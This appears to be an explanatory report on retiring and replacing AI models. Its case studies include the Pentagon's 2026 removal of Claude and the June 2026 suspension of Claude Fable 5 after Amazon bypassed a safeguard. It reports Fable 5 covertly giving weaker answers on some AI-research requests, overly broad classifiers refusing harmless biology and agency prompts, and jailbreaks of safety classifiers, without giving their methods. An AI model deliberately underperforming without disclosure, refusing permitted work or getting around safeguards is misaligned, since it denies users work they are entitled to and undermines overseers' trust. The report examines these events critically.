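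Eleven models passed Verint's internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Two of them could not reliably produce the format that Verint's software reads, three were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. Claude Haiku 4.5, the successor that Anthropic recommends, was the most accurate, but it cost more and was available in fewer regions. No model both covered every region and could process files, so Verint chose Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for files. The new arrangement was cheaper and faster than the old one and at least as accurate.

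Much of the effort went into testing. Three people graded 146 answers by hand to check how reliable Verint's automatic graders were. On the company's own questions, the best automatic grader passed about 38 per cent of the wrong answers.

The prompt needed less work than Verint expected. Its engineers rewrote it for Nova 2 Lite by hand and with automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better than the one written for Claude. Tursio, another software company, found its first change of model much harder, and it took a couple of months. Tursio then adopted a routine, which *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes. Engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite only the prompts that fail, and repeat until every task passes. They then check the software's current workload and add any new failures to the test set. The routine cut the time for a change of model to a couple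 of weeks.

Customers who have fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on their own examples, lose that version too. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o with the base model on 14 January 2027. The last customers eligible for self-service fine-tuning have to start training any replacement there before 6 January, when OpenAI stops accepting new jobs from them. Microsoft plans to keep running its customers' fine-tuned copies of one GPT-4o version until October 2027.

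An agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, also depends on its tools. On 17 September 2026 Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent, whose tools for reading and editing files had different names and settings. Customers who ran those tools on their own machines had 18 days to change their code before the old version shut down. OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder, a product for assembling agents, to close on 30 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Its users had to move whole agents to another product.

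Someone may also have to approve the new model. GitHub announced on 7 May that Copilot would drop GPT-4.1 (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1*, 2026) and confirmed the removal on 2 June (*GPT-4.1 deprecated*, 2026). Administrators at large companies sometimes had to enable the alternative before their staff could select it. That takes a few clicks, but a military system may need to be recertified when its model changes.

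### How much notice customers get

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises developers at least 60 days' notice before a model's retirement, while OpenAI promises six months for most models. Microsoft sets a retirement date when it launches a model. Google Cloud typically did the same in March 2026, with the date usually about a year after launch. By May, it was waiting until the next stable version was out before announcing a date.

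| Host | Notice for standard models | On the retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised versions | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version is out | Requests usually fail |
| Microsoft Azure | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Automatic upgrade for some customers; requests fail for others |

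OpenAI and Google can retire preview versions, which companies release for early testing, with about two weeks' notice, and Microsoft can do so with 30 days' notice. OpenAI and Microsoft also reserve the right to shorten any notice period for safety, security or compliance reasons.

Providers have sometimes given less notice than these policies suggest. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API in three months, half the period it promises for generally available models. One complaint on OpenAI's community forum was that the shutdown came "without required notice". Anthropic twice gave developers about six months' notice in the first half of 2025, but since December 2025 it has announced six rounds of retirements with 60 to 62 days' notice each.

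Google has replaced its models fastest. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it announced that requests for that model now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and is due to redirect requests for it to another model on 15 December, after two weeks' notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

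Redirecting requests avoids an outage, but a company's software can then start using a model the company has never tested. Google warned that Argon's replacement may reason for longer on complex tasks, which would increase customers' bills and waiting times.

A model's retirement date also depends on where a customer bought access. Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, Patel (2026) asked in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* whether software running on Azure would soon stop working too. The answer was that some Azure customers had until 31 March and others until 1 October.

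### Whether longer notice helps

Kim's study of public code suggests that longer notice reduces late replacements, meaning those made after the shutdown. About 89 per cent of replacements of retired Anthropic models were late, compared with about one in seven for OpenAI's Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants that OpenAI closed after a year's notice. Kim estimates that making the notice period 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late replacement by roughly three-quarters.

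The length of notice probably doesn't fully explain whether replacements are made on time. Leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan. Users had six months' notice before an early version of GPT-4 that could read images was retired, but 97 per cent of its replacements were still late.

A late change did not always mean that something had broken. Two people who read a sample of the changes classed 40 per cent of the genuine late ones as repairs to working services, while others involved software that may not have been in active use. Some failures were easy to miss. After losing its model, one program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Companies with paying customers would presumably notice such failures sooner than the owners of many public projects, although Kim found that popular projects were late about as often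 as obscure ones.

### GPT-4.5's removal from the API, 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4.5 Preview on 14 July. When it emailed them a reminder in June, developers reacted on X as if the decision were new, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* (2025). Some praised the model's tone and reliability. A co-founder of Raindrop.AI, which makes software for monitoring AI products, called the removal "tragic" and said GPT-4.5 was one of the two models they used most. Another user asked what the model had been for.

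OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as an experiment and said that lessons from it, particularly about creativity and nuance in writing, would benefit later models. Some developers suspected that the model cost too much to run. OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for subscribers, but that was little help to companies whose software sent requests automatically.

Developers could switch to nearly 40 other OpenAI models, but those who had picked GPT-4.5 for its writing could not count on any of them to write the same way. OpenAI kept to its plan despite developers' objections, yet two months later it restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT within days of removing it. The developers had a weaker case because they had received three months' notice and had built on a model labelled a preview. There were also probably far fewer of them than ChatGPT users.

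Some businesses rely on models that are still labeled as previews. In a forum post titled *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview*, a Google customer explained that its system used a preview model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, and that it considered even minor changes in that output a serious risk.

### How a better model breaks working software

Suppose a company gives its old and new models the same 10,000 tasks. The old model gets 9,000 right and the new one 9,300.

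| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

The new model fixes 700 mistakes and makes 400 new ones. Customers are likely to notice the 400 new mistakes because they relied on the old model's correct answers. They had probably found other ways to handle the tasks the old model failed, and may not try the new one on those tasks for some time.

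Researchers call these 400 cases negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper from Apple, tested whether extra training to make an updated model compatible with its predecessor could reduce them. The training cut negative flips by 40 per cent in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, which would leave 240 of the 400 cases above. On mathematics questions, it cut them by 29 per cent between two versions of Microsoft's small model Phi. But where the new version was much better than the old one, the reduction was only 1 to 5 per cent. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a customer who rents a hosted model cannot use it.

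Published test scores do not show how many flips to expect. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the model beat Gemini 3.7 Flash on six of seven tests. On one of the six, a programming test called SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose from 60.4 to 61.6 per cent. The new model might have solved everything the old one did plus an extra 1.2 per cent of the tasks, or it might have solved an extra 6.2 per cent and failed 5 per cent that the old one had solved.

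A company's own tests may be too small to catch the answers that a new model gets wrong and the old one got right. Verint's internal set had 51 questions. If 4 per cent of answers go from right to wrong, as in the example, a set that size would include about two of them on average, with a one-in-eight chance of including none (0.96⁵¹ ≈ 0.125). Verint also used 200 public questions, but these were less like the questions its customers ask.

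Agents make the problem worse because one error can spoil a whole job. Suppose a job consists of five independent tasks like those in the table, all of which must succeed. The old model completes 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the jobs and the new one 0.93⁵, or 70 per cent. But the new model succeeds on only 8,600 of every 9,000 tasks that the old one completed, so it fails 1 − (8,600/9,000)⁵, or about 20 per cent, of the jobs that used to work, compared with 4.4 per cent of single tasks. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which would lower both figures.

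Few developers seem to check for this. Only 4.5 per cent of the changes Kim collected mentioned a set of tests in their descriptions.

### Whether switching costs are rising

The spread of agents is the best reason to expect that replacing a model will take more work. In Kim's data, the median replacement added 6 lines of code to programs that only sent prompts, 63 to agents and other programs that gave the model tools, and 155 to programs that searched a collection of documents for the model. Only about 13 per cent of the programs used tools, so the typical replacement would add more code if agents became the norm.

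Retirements have also become more frequent. According to trackers Kim cites, models typically lasted 18 to 24 months in the past and now last 6 to 12. If models last half as long, each replacement must cost half as much to keep a company's yearly bill the same. Tursio's improvement from months to weeks would more than offset this, but not every company will achieve it.

Some customers have to switch models twice in quick succession. In June 2026 OpenAI recommended gpt-5.4-nano to users of gpt-5-nano, which it will shut down on 11 December, according to a reply in *Clarification needed*. OpenAI has since scheduled gpt-5.4-nano for shutdown on 1 April 2027. It now recommends a newer model, but customers who followed the first advice will have to test their software again.

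Long contracts are a weaker reason to expect rising costs, at least at Microsoft, because customers who reserve computing capacity there can use it for a different model. The contract ties them to Microsoft's cloud more than to the model they started with.

The technical barriers between suppliers have fallen. By November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed Gemini 4 models and three Meta models that accept requests in OpenAI's format. The same catalogue offered Claude and DeepSeek. A shared format makes it easier to send requests to a new model, but its answers can still differ from the old model's.

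Some organisations have used this freedom. Verint left Anthropic for two other suppliers. In March 2026, the German university RWTH Aachen announced that its AI service would drop GPT-4o in twelve days, and it made the open model gpt-oss-120b the default (*Default Model Update and gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini Model Discontinuation (v1.14.0)*, 2026). OpenAI made both models, but it cannot retire copies of gpt-oss-120b.

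Most developers in Kim's data kept their old supplier, but 16 per cent added a second one, which gives them a fallback. Kim found that only 3 per cent of replacements were in programs that already had a routing service or similar layer, which lets a program switch models without changes throughout its code. These replacements were late about as often as the rest, and their median change was larger, at 20 lines against 8, perhaps because complex programs are more likely to have such a layer.

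AI can also do some of the work. OpenAI tells customers that its coding agent, Codex, can move a project to the recommended model. In Kim's data, an AI coding assistant was listed as a co-author on 43 per cent of the changes, though that does not show how much the assistant did or whether it saved time.

For simple software, the cost of changing the code is already small and is probably falling. Checking the new model's behaviour costs more, and that cost is likely to grow as companies give models longer tasks. AI can help with the checks, but Verint's experience with automatic graders suggests that people will still have to check some of the results.

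A sudden withdrawal would make the checking harder. Verint compared every candidate with the old model, and OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models before they switch. Once the old model is gone, a company can do this only if it has saved enough of that model's answers. In Kim's data, developers show little sign of learning from experience to prepare. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73 per cent of the changes came after the shutdown, both at the first retirement and at later ones, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

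## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, 2026

In February 2026, shortly before a war with Iran began, the US Department of Defense ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude and gave them six months to remove it. Anthropic was still willing to supply Claude, whereas Verint had to replace its model because Anthropic was retiring it. The staff and contractors finished by early October, more than a month late but sooner than some people close to the work had predicted.

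### How Claude became part of military systems

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

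Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in Air Force Times. Its best-known use was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven relied on prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent, ran on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. This probably made it easier to remove than a model that operates other systems.

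Anthropic had less control over these copies of Claude than a developer usually has over a hosted model. The district court found that the company had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, and its usage policy was binding only as a contract. The decision to remove Claude was therefore the customer's.

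### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use technology within the law. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official also made the practical objection that the two categories left considerable grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate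 every use or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar experience in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

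Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal designation followed on 3 March.

*Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. It also reports that former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, objected in a letter that the designation was meant for threats from foreign adversaries.

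Anthropic objected to the designation and the wider ban, but not to losing the Pentagon as a customer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier.

### What people expected in March

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, and the magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes. Getting security approval and adapting the software built around Claude would take much longer.

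A new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor expected recertification to take months. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office took months.

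Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Much of the work built on Claude also had to be redone. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Staff who had created agents to search large amounts of data expected to lose those agents, and some had already gone back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Programmers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, although a senior official said they should not rely on a single tool.

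A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were delaying the removal because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. This was a reasonable gamble for a single office, since a settlement would have spared it from switching away from Claude and back again. But if there was no settlement, the office would have less time to find a replacement.

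Organisations with several suppliers were calmer. The defence company Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Ten defence startups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures were replacing Claude within days of the ban, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

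### What happened

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. It later added protections against domestic surveillance, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Despite the deal, the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

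Pressure on contractors grew over the summer. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported in *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September.

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the move was complete and that the rest would be finished by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, does not say what Michael was counting. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10 per cent could have included some of the most heavily used ones.

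In early October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report, says the original target was the end of August and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. But Qué! complained in *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) that nobody had explained the delay.

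The removal took just over seven months, from Trump's order to the BBC's report on 5 October. This was roughly half of Saunders's estimate, perhaps because he had described replacing a whole system, whereas Palantir could keep most of Maven and change the model inside it. The Pentagon also treated the move as urgent and may have approved the new models faster than usual. It is unclear whether the reviews were as thorough as the ones Claude had passed.

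### When Claude left Maven

Michael also said on 10 September that all the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". But the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude had still been in active use the week before the Pentagon's announcement, including in operations against Iran, according to the Russian-language site Hronika's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). The article also describes Claude as deeply embedded in Maven.

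If those operations used Claude through Maven, Michael was wrong or was describing only part of the system. Maven could have had a new default model while some teams still used Claude in older workflows. Both accounts could also be true if the remaining users reached Claude through other classified software. Michael had a reason to make the move sound further along than it was, and some of the BBC's sources had left the military and may not have been up to date.

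A large organisation can announce that it has removed a model while copies of it, or workflows that call it, remain in use. If the model were dangerous, somebody would have to check every system rather than rely on reports from the offices that ran them.

### Whether the replacements were as good

The people who carried out the change say it went well. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS on 11 October that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

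Neither man is a neutral judge. Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar said that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. A contractor had told Reuters in March that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor's account does not prove Michael wrong, because the competing models may have improved by September.

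One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the lack of API access on GenAI.mil, which also did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Much of the gap would probably have remained if GenAI.mil had offered Claude with the same limits, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the replacement models.

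"No operational impact" is also hard to reconcile with staff going back to Excel in March. Sankar may have meant only that military operations continued without interruption, which can be true even when work slows down considerably.

Kahn warned that people who had learned Claude's typical mistakes over months of use might keep looking for those while the new model made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk that staff would trust the AI too much in the early stages. This problem would be even harder to see, because an analyst who accepted a wrong summary would not notice a disruption, and the error would not count against the claim that the change had gone smoothly.

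Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is many times the value of its $200 million agreement, so most of the claimed loss must have come from other customers. The company also gained some public support, and more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March. The Pentagon and its contractors spent money and staff time on the move, and Saunders expected the amounts to be substantial.

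### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the government had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked key measures early in the case (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*) and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.

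The government's only written justification was a four-page memo. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation. They were even talking about using its new model, Mythos, in sensitive work, although a separate export order had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 in June.

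The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the other law, reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October and that the case was still open in November.

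The majority in Washington took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. According to Lin's findings, Anthropic could not have shut Claude down remotely. The model could still have refused a request because of how Anthropic had trained it, as the commercial version did at the Centers for Disease Control. That risk is a valid reason to choose a different supplier, but the military could test the model for such refusals before relying on it.

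Neither case threatened the removal itself. MeriTalk reported that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. The Pentagon had probably moved most of its work off Claude by the August ruling. An office that had kept Claude in case Anthropic won in court therefore gained nothing, even though the company did win one of its cases.

### Replacing a model and doing without one

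The military replaced Claude in its classified systems in about seven months, while fighting a war. It did so even though Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting, staff preferred Claude to its rivals, and some of them resisted the order. The removal had held into the autumn, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that AI is becoming too entrenched to remove.

In an emergency, such as the discovery that Claude was deceiving its users, the Pentagon could presumably have cut off access in much less than seven months, but its staff would then have had to work without a replacement for weeks or months. Because the dispute was about contract terms, officials could keep using Claude until other models were ready. They had always planned for what one of them called an "orderly replacement" in February.

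It is even less clear how the military would manage without any large language model. According to Sankar, the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. They do broadly the same work as Claude. If all large language models shared a dangerous fault, none of these would be a safe fallback.

Sankar gave a rough idea of how much the military would lose. He said planning 1,000 strikes in a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that is 4,000 hours of work reduced to four. Sankar's company sells the system, and the comparison does not measure the quality of the plans. But even if he overstated the saving tenfold, the old method would take 100 times as much labour as using AI. The military could go back to it only if it still had enough trained planners.

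Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whether or not it had fallen out with Anthropic, because any developer's model might fall behind its rivals. Lockheed's calm response to the ban supports his conclusion. Under the new arrangement, people who build AI applications for the military can choose among several models, including open ones that no supplier can take back. This should make any one model easier to remove. But it also makes it safer to build AI into more of the military's work, which would make it harder to give up all the models at once.

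## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an order from the Commerce Department led it to cut off both models for every customer worldwide in a single evening. The Pentagon, by comparison, needed seven months to stop using Claude. Most customers waited 19 days to regain access to the two models.

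### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strict safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software against attack. In April, Anthropic had withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public, partly because it considered the model too dangerous.

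Safety classifiers provide much of Fable 5's protection against misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. They also screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8. It had deliberately set the classifiers broadly enough to flag some harmless requests, because making them more precise would have delayed the release.

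### The hidden safeguard

Under one restriction, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer to anyone who asked for help with certain work on advanced AI models, without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, a 319-page safety document. Willison (2026) quotes the card's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

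AI researchers complained. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued for the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would not use it for frontier AI research but everyone else could. The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible. Opus 4.8 would openly answer flagged requests in the app, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

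Anthropic kept the restriction but dropped the secrecy, which was the hardest part to defend. A researcher who gets a deliberately poor answer may abandon a good idea or spend days looking for a fault in their own code. Secret restrictions also make real faults harder to find. Anthropic had relied on users' reports to trace the problems with Claude in 2025 and early 2026, and those reports are less useful if some bad answers are intentional.

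### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

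Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Even an American company's account could have had foreign employees using it. The government had not ordered a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). The shutdown was in the news by 12:25 am, about seven hours after the letter arrived (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

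The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models, so analysts disagreed about its motives. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites some reports suggesting that Amazon had warned Anthropic before going to the White House.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, expected the company and the government to settle their dispute within 48 hours, but the talks took more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds got it back soon afterwards,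 according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because Anthropic already knew which organisations used it but could not vet everyone who used Fable 5.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

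The best arguments for the order come from Anthropic's own statements. The company had said that models of this class could cause serious damage without safeguards, and only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Amazon bypassed one of them within three days. In a short test before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. On 12 June, officials could not be sure how far Amazon's method would go. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, had little sympathy for a company that described its product as a weapon, because "eventually a government takes you at your word".

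Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed nothing special about Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find everything Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. For the one result that went further, every model Anthropic tested did as well as Fable 5, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. The US government also had no power to make Moonshot, a Chinese company, withdraw Kimi.

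These tests show what Amazon had found, but not what a more persistent attacker might have found with the same method. Anthropic also ran them itself, with a great deal of money at stake. However, it said the government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the specific finding. Officials could reasonably have wanted a few days to check it, but 18 days is harder to justify.

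Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same rule to every developer. A government could avoid that result by holding more capable models to a stricter standard, but it would have to state that standard, and the government had not done so in June.

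Some observers suspected a political motive because the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. He found it odd that the administration would deny the models to Britain while favouring exports of advanced AI chips to China.

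### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, Fable 5 may give some information but not enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic did not report retraining Fable 5, so the restored model probably has the same weights, with a stricter filter.

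Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier and wider access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security. Officials will be able to test the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic will also tell them about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for their research. The company called for a voluntary standard across the industry. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyse and approve" Fable 5, according to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and the word "approve" suggests something closer to a licence than a voluntary standard.

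To make the next dispute easier to settle, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. An agreed scale might have spared customers the shutdown, or at least given the two sides a specific point to argue about. The scale's weakness is that the companies drafting it would lose money if a high score led to a withdrawal.

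### Complaints after the return

Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had become worse, saying that it would not answer basic biology questions and that it handed more programming work to Opus 4.8. Only the programming complaint was clearly about something new. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions since the launch, but few people had had time to notice in June.

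Subscribers had a separate complaint about price. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, until 22 June, and then charge extra for it, but the model was suspended for the last ten days of that period. After the model returned, Anthropic included it until 7 July, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly limit, and later extended the period to 12 July.

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, after rewriting its rules for which requests are dangerous, consulting experts and retraining the classifier on new examples. In tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to another model, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model,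 by then Opus 5.

Anthropic had a better safeguard ready before it loosened the old one, so the change looks like a correction and not just a concession to annoyed customers. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it did not publish the share that each version missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made misuse easier.

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with further safeguards for business customers and restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The model at the centre of the June dispute thus had a successor within twelve weeks of its launch.

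### What the suspension cost customers

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which probably means everyone who could have used it. Far fewer could have built anything on it in three days. Those who had were left with an unusually good fallback. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's strongest generally available model until 9 June, so businesses could mostly return to the previous week's settings. Project Glasswing members could presumably return to Mythos Preview, which the order did not name and which Anthropic had described as nearly as strong as Mythos 5.

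Customers with long, complicated tasks probably lost the most, because Fable 5 had its biggest lead over earlier models on those tasks. In an early test, the payments company Stripe used it to make a change throughout a program of 50 million lines in one day. Stripe estimated that the job would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. A company in the middle of such a job on 12 June would have had to finish it with a weaker model or wait.

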